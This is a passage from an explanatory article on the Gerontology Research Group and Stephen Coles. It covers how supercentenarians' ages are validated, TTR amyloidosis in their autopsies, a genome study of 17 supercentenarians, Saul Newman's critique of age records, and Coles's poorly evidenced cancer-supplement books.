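Not everyone took the group seriously at first. Robert Young, who runs its supercentenarian database, recalls that in 2000 Coles listed the demographer James Vaupel, founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany, on the GRG's website, and that Vaupel demanded his name be removed. Young writes that there was a feeling among scientists that the GRG was for people promoting anti-ageing supplements. In 2019 Vaupel told him that Coles's reputation in the field was very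 high. Young is not a neutral source, but he had no reason to invent the parts of this account that reflect badly on the group.

After Coles died in 2014, his colleague John Adams became director. The GRG now works from Los Angeles, Atlanta and Warsaw. Young and Wacław Jan Kroczek manage the database with help from correspondents in different countries. The group still updates its tables and supplies data to Guinness World Records.

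### Checking an age

Most people who say they are extremely old are not. Austad and Pes (2025), in *The validity of Blue Zones demography*, trace the usual way of checking such claims, called age validation, to William Thoms, a nineteenth-century sceptic. In its modern form it goes roughly like this:

1. The investigator looks for a record from around the time of birth, such as a birth certificate, a baptismal entry or an early census. A document from sixty years later may only repeat what the person told an official.
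2. The investigator searches the same records for anyone else with that name, especially a brother or sister.
3. Later documents connect the child to the old person. A marriage certificate, for example, explains a change of surname. One Italian website that lists supercentenarians also requires proof that the person was alive at some age between 20 and 100, according to *Immune-Inflammatory Response in Lifespan*.
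4. If the person is still alive, the investigator interviews them and their relatives, and compares the answers with the documents. A mother who was apparently 58 when her last child was born is a warning sign.
5. If the investigator cannot resolve a contradiction, the claim fails.

The GRG required at least three independent documents. Independence matters because a passport issued from a birth certificate will repeat any mistake in the certificate. The passport can show who is using an identity now, but it is not independent evidence of the date of birth.

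Austad and Pes describe a Sardinian woman who had apparently died at 110. Researchers reconstructed her family from civil and church registers and found that her parents had two daughters with the same name, born three years apart. Sardinian parents often reused the name of a child who had died. The birth record belonged to the elder sister, but the long-lived woman was the younger one. She was about 107 when she died, so the researchers removed her from the list.

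A birth certificate, a marriage certificate and an identity card might all have supported her claim, which is why demographers grade the evidence. At level D they have only unverified dates, and at level C a birth registration. Level B adds the person's life story, and level A adds a reconstruction of the family, which exposed the mistake in Sardinia.

### How long, and why not longer

Coles used the GRG's list for a 2004 paper on the demographics of supercentenarians. Average life expectancy had risen steadily for a century, but he did not think it realistic to expect the same pace indefinitely. He also concluded that the record of 122 years, set by Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997, would be "exceedingly difficult to break in our lifetime" without a new kind of medical breakthrough.

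Simple arithmetic supports him. If people past 110 have an even chance of surviving each further year, which is close to demographers' usual estimate, about one supercentenarian in 4,100 (1 in 2¹²) would survive the twelve years to 122. By 2015 the GRG had validated just over 2,000 supercentenarians.

The record still stood in September 2026, when the oldest living person was Ethel Caterham of the UK, aged 117 (Saunders, 2026, *This is the oldest person in the world alive today*). On the same assumption, she has about a 2 per cent chance of beating it. But the number of supercentenarians is growing, and with enough of them, someone would eventually beat the record without any breakthrough.

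### Twelve autopsies

Coles performed autopsies on 12 supercentenarians, more than any other pathologist, according to the GRG. *Leading from the Front to the Last*, a post on the rejuvenation research advocacy blog Fight Aging!, reports that he identified TTR amyloidosis as a predominant cause of death. Transthyretin (TTR), a protein that carries a thyroid hormone and vitamin A in the blood, can lose its shape in old age and form clumps called amyloid. These can build up in the heart until it is too stiff to pump properly.

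If amyloidosis kills people who have escaped every other cause of death, a drug against it might let them live longer. Coles and Young took up this idea in a 2012 commentary, calling amyloidosis "the next frontier in human life extension".

Larger studies give the idea some support. *Associations of cardiovascular biomarkers and plasma albumin with exceptional survival* cites autopsies of 140 centenarians and 96 people aged 75 to 95. The pathologists found amyloid disease of the heart in 11.3 per cent of the centenarians and in none of the younger group. Recent heart attacks were less common in the centenarians, at 5.9 per cent against 20.5 per cent.

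Although the disease becomes more common at very old ages, nearly nine in ten centenarians did not have it. It may be much more common at 110 than at 100, but twelve autopsies are too few to tell how much more. A pathologist who finds amyloid in a heart also still has to decide whether it caused the death.

### Seventeen genomes

Coles believed that extreme longevity was mainly inherited. After dozens of interviews, he wrote that supercentenarians had "virtually nothing in common" except long-lived close relatives. Some of them smoked, as Young told the Associated Press. Relatives also share homes, habits and incomes, so the family pattern suggested inheritance but did not prove it. Coles went further and announced, before the results were published, that he and his collaborators had identified "a variety of longevity-determining genes".

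Coles co-authored *Whole-Genome Sequencing of the World's Oldest People* (Gierman, Fortney and colleagues, 2014), a study of the complete DNA of 17 supercentenarians, people aged 110 or older. It found no significant evidence that a single gene explained their long lives. The oldest subject lived to 116. One had worked as a paediatrician until 103, and another had driven a car until 107. Only two had a known history of a major age-related disease, one of cancer and one of Alzheimer's.

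To avoid confusing longevity with ancestry or sex, the team used only the 13 white women for the main analysis. They compared the women with 379 Europeans from a public database, looking for rare DNA variants that alter a protein. With 13,892 variants to test, some would look important by luck, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by that number. A variant counted only if chance would produce a result that strong less than about 3.6 times in a million.

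That is a demanding standard for 13 people. If exactly four of the 392 people in the comparison carry a variant, the probability that all four are among the 13 supercentenarians is

(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (392 × 391 × 390 × 389) ≈ 0.0000007

which passes. With three carriers the probability is about 0.00003, which does not. The study could therefore detect a variant that about a third of the women shared, provided that it was absent from the comparison group, but it would miss one that only two or three of them had.

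No variant passed. The team then checked whether many of the women had changes in the same gene, even if the changes differed. To pass this test, a gene would have needed changes in seven of the 13 women and in none of the comparison group, which had only 34 people. Again they found nothing. They followed up the best candidate, a gene called TSHZ3, in 99 people aged 98 to 105. Altered copies made up 4 per cent of the total, compared with 2.5 per cent in 4,300 other people, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17).

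Gierman and colleagues concluded that all supercentenarians were extremely unlikely to carry rare variants in the same gene. They did not rule out inheritance, since longevity could depend on many genes with small effects, or on the parts of DNA that do not code for proteins, which they did not analyse. In twin studies, genes account for roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the variation in lifespan.

The most surprising result was that one subject carried a mutation associated with a potentially fatal heart disease, yet had no known symptoms, lived past 110 and died of something else. The authors advised caution when explaining the mutation to a young person who carries it.

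### Are the ages real?

All this work depends on the ages being right. Saul Justin Newman, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that a great many are wrong, and the records he has analysed include the GRG's.

His argument starts from the claim, which he made to Michigan Public (2024), that no hospital machine can measure a person's age. If someone's documents are consistently wrong, he argues, nobody can detect the error. Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy* (2026) reproduces a longer version of his argument. Demographers reply that undetected errors must be rare, and he asks how they can know that.

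Newman also points out that errors become more common with age, even if they start out rare. Imagine a register of 10,000 people listed as 100 years old, of whom 100 are really 90. About one in 1,000 of the true centenarians might reach 110, or ten people. The 90-year-olds are much more likely to survive another decade. If one in 20 does, the register will also contain five people listed as 110 who are really 100. The share of errors will have risen from 1 per cent to a third without any new mistakes.

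Newman has indirect evidence that this happens. According to *Red zones*, a 2025 paper that summarises his analysis, the introduction of birth certificates in the United States was associated with an 80 per cent fall in the number of recorded supercentenarians. In Italy, poorer regions with lower life expectancy had proportionally more of them. In Greece, Newman says, at least 72 per cent of centenarian records were cases of pension fraud, in which relatives did not report a death.

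Demographers have answered Newman since at least 2018. *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (Wachter, 2018) replied to an earlier paper in which he argued that errors could explain why death rates among very old Italians seem to level off. Wachter objected that Newman's model implied implausibly high error rates. Italian officials also entered births in order, in a separate bound volume for each year, so a clerk could not easily record someone in the wrong year. This answers the argument about clerical errors well, but it doesn't exclude a swapped identity, like that of the Sardinian sisters, in which the certificate is genuine but belongs to someone else.

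Pension fraud is easier to deal with, because researchers cannot interview a dead person or take a blood sample from one. In 2010 Japanese registries disagreed about whether some 230,000 centenarians were alive. According to Austad and Pes, officials searched for them and found that about 600 were really missing. None of the 600 was in Okinawa, a region famous for long lives. Newman had observed that centenarians there were most common where American bombing had burned the birth records. Austad and Pes reply that copies survived. When researchers checked the records of 52 Okinawan centenarians, the stated ages of 49 matched.

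Pes helped to discover the first of the "blue zones", places known for long lives, so he has a stake in the argument. He and Austad also stress that the blue-zone claims concern people over 90, not over 110, which means their defence only partly covers the GRG's lists. The American figure is probably the hardest for the GRG to explain. Without a birth certificate, a validator may have to rely on an early census. A census that lists a girl as two years old rules out an error of twenty years, but it does not prove that she is the woman who claims to be 112.

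The dispute became more public in 2026 with Newman's book *Morbid*. Science News' *Morbid doesn’t want you to fall for antiaging hype* praised it as "a salient takedown of longevity science". In *The long standing dumpster fire of ‘longevity science’ books*, Fletcher (2026) agreed that errors in birth dates are a serious problem for studies of centenarians, including Guinness records, but thought the book did little damage to the rest of the field. *The Science Behind Blue Zones*, by Dan Buettner, who promotes blue zones for a living, includes an open letter from researchers on ageing. The letter attacks Newman's lack of training in demography, which does not answer his numbers.

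It seems reasonable to trust individual cases with a reconstructed family history and to be wary of statistics drawn from whole lists. Calment's case is one of the best documented, with at least 30 supporting records, though in 2019 a Russian researcher, Nikolay Zak, argued that she had died in 1934 and that someone else had used her identity. The errors matter less for Coles's 2004 conclusion than for the genome study. They mostly make people look older than they are, so correcting them would make an age of 122 look even harder to reach. In the genome study, any subject who was younger than recorded would have weakened the signal the researchers were looking for.

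### The books on cancer

Coles's popular books are harder to defend. In 1999 he and David Steinman published a question-and-answer book on IP-6, a compound found in bran and seeds and sold as a supplement. Its subtitle was "Nature's Ultimate Anti-Cancer Pill". The evidence at the time came mostly from cells and laboratory animals. Many substances slow tumours in a dish or a mouse and then fail in patients, so nobody could have known that IP-6 was an effective treatment for cancer.

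*Extraordinary Healing* (2011) promoted the work of Mirko Beljanski, a French biologist who believed that certain plant molecules could restore damaged DNA and stop diseased cells from multiplying. The publisher's description, on the bookseller Powell's website, credits his discoveries with "many miraculous cures" and with longer survival for thousands of cancer patients, including the French president François Mitterrand. But Mitterrand had prostate cancer, which can progress slowly, and he also received conventional treatment, so his survival cannot show whether Beljanski's products helped. Testing that would require a trial comparing similar patients who did and did not receive them.

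These books were also bad for the GRG, which was trying to overcome its association with supplement sellers. Coles required three independent documents before he would accept a stranger's date of birth, and a claim to have cured cancer needs far better evidence than a date of birth.
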